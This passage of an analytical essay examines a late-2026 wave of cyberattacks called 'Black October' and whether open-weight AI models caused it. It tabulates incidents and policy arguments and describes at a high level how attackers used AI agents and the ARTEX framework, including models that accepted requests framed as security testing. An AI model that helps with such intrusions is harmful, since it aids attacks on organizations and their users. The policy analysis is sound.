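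Another argument is that society can bear the harm from open weights even though they will help criminals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates dangers that people must prevent from those they can respond to after seeing them. A hostile superintelligent AI would try to hide its plans until it could win, so waiting for it to act would be foolish. Criminal hacking may do billions of dollars in damage, but people get hacked every day, so society could see how bad the problem is before deciding what to do. However, a developer that sees the damage can withhold its next model but cannot recall the one it released, and an attack on a water supply may do harm that no later policy can repair.

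The arguments lead to different policies:

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Defenders have more people and chips, and can test code first | A monitored service that anyone can join |
| Vetting leaves out small organizations | Broader and faster vetting |
| Weights leak and rivals catch up | No particular policy, since it shows only that restriction is hard to enforce |
| A provider may refuse or cut off a defender | Open weights, perhaps of less capable models |
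| Gatekeepers gain political power | Open weights, or legal limits on gatekeepers |
| Dependence on Chinese models is dangerous | American open weights for ordinary work |
| Defensive technology should be widespread (d/acc) | Publishing tools that mainly defend |
| Society can absorb criminal hacking | Open weights, as long as the damage stays bearable |

Saxe's argument about defenders' advantages comes closest to a claim of defense-dominance, and he uses it to support a monitored service. The arguments for open weights are mostly about independence, politics or how much damage people are willing to accept.

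### Black October

Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights, after its two-week delay, was close to a natural experiment. More than a month later, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that little had visibly changed. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump.

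The emergency over PHP and a series of other incidents came next, and people in the security industry began to call them "Black October". The following cases come from a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Wilson's *What happened in Black October?*, and Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*.

| Incident | AI's reported part |
|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Researchers found them with AI, and attackers then made millions of attempts to exploit them |
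| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | A criminal used AI agents that worked autonomously |
| Attacks with ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool | AI agents automated attacks on hundreds of organizations |
| Theft of about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | Many blame a North Korean group, but Wilson names no AI model |
| Attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets | People suspected AI, without public confirmation |
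| Tampering with updates for the backup program AOMEI Backupper | None reported, and it took place between April and July |

The supermarket case shows how easily people can mistake a possible cause for a known one. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working attacks on the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. This makes it plausible that the attackers used AI, but it doesn't show that they did.

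*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, published in The Business Times, describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Many of the firms reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October than in the same period of 2025 or the rest of 2026. Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as a year earlier, and on October 29 it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October. Rapid7's incident total rose by 41 percent, while its number of severe incidents stayed level.

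These figures are strong evidence that something changed, but they don't measure the size of the change well. A victim that calls three companies may appear in several counts. Emergency warnings about PHP may also have led organizations to look for break-ins they would otherwise have missed. Wiz's threefold increase, for instance, was in requests to investigate suspected breaches, not in confirmed breaches.

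Reports from November and December suggest that attackers used AI to carry out known techniques faster. ARTEX lets an operator set a goal, then uses AI agents to plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), Microsoft found that the tool introduces no new techniques. In one campaign, a group aligned with the Chinese state tried common passwords on many Microsoft 365 accounts and failed more than 151,000 times, but still went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In another case, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed passwords and keys to taking data. In December, 444's *Annyi AI-alapú hackertámadás van, hogy Kanadában több állami honlapot is lekapcsolhatnak* (2026) reported that Canada's cyber security center had also found that the flaws and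 techniques had long been familiar, but that AI left defenders less time to respond.

This partly supports Saxe. The group relied on guessable passwords rather than unknown flaws, so a shortage of flaws may not have been limiting attackers. But it also weakens his argument that attackers had little to gain, because AI did work that would otherwise have taken skilled people much longer. Restricting only the models that are best at finding new flaws wouldn't have prevented such attacks.

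Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on November 24 that such agents "trade stealth for speed", producing so much traffic that they are easier to detect. This gives defenders an advantage for now, but the agency warned that future versions may be quieter.

### Three possible causes

Open weights may have caused some of the increase. In November, the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and didn't noticeably refuse requests presented as security testing. But attackers can download these models or pay a company to run them, and we can't tell which from the model's name. The FBI also found that attacks with ARTEX began in August or earlier. Z.ai only announced GLM-5.3 that month, so its release can't explain all of them.

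Suppose investigators traced 100 additional break-ins to models with published weights. In 30 cases the attackers ran the model on their own machines, and in the other 70 they used a hosted service. If the developers had kept the weights private but sold the same service, those 70 could still have happened. Publishing the weights would therefore have been necessary for at most 30 break-ins, and for fewer if some of those attackers would have used the service instead.

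ARTEX shows how hard it is to reverse publication. Its developer withdrew the code on October 8 after reports of abuse, but people kept sharing copies. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

Closed models also contributed. The Calif researchers who turned the PHP flaws into an attack used OpenAI's models, and the operation Amazon observed used stolen keys to AI services. ARTEX can connect to both closed and open models. An accurate count of the attacks that used each model would therefore have to include attackers' use of closed services under stolen identities.

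The search for flaws, by attackers or defenders, may also have caused part of the increase. AI doubled the number of flaws publicly disclosed per month during 2026, according to Google research cited by the Center for AI Safety. Microsoft's largest update ever fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of which defenders had apparently found with Claude. Attackers can learn from published fixes, but a disclosed flaw doesn't necessarily lead to an attack, and nobody has shown how many October break-ins used recently disclosed flaws.

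In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier writing but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly and difficult change in how people work with software, though he still distinguished this from the collapse of public infrastructure. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

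We can't tell from October what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been public in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, vetted defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair flaws. If the damage in October was limited, those repairs may be part of the reason, in which case an open release in April would have done more harm. GLM-5.3 may also be an imperfect substitute for Mythos. According to Axios, it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests of how well models build attacks. On the other hand, an open release would have let many more defenders start repairing their systems in April.

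Better evidence may come from the ARTEX control panels and AI companies' records. Investigators could use these to find out which model each attacker used, where it ran, and whether the target had a recently disclosed flaw. They would also need to know how many attacks the same models helped defenders prevent.
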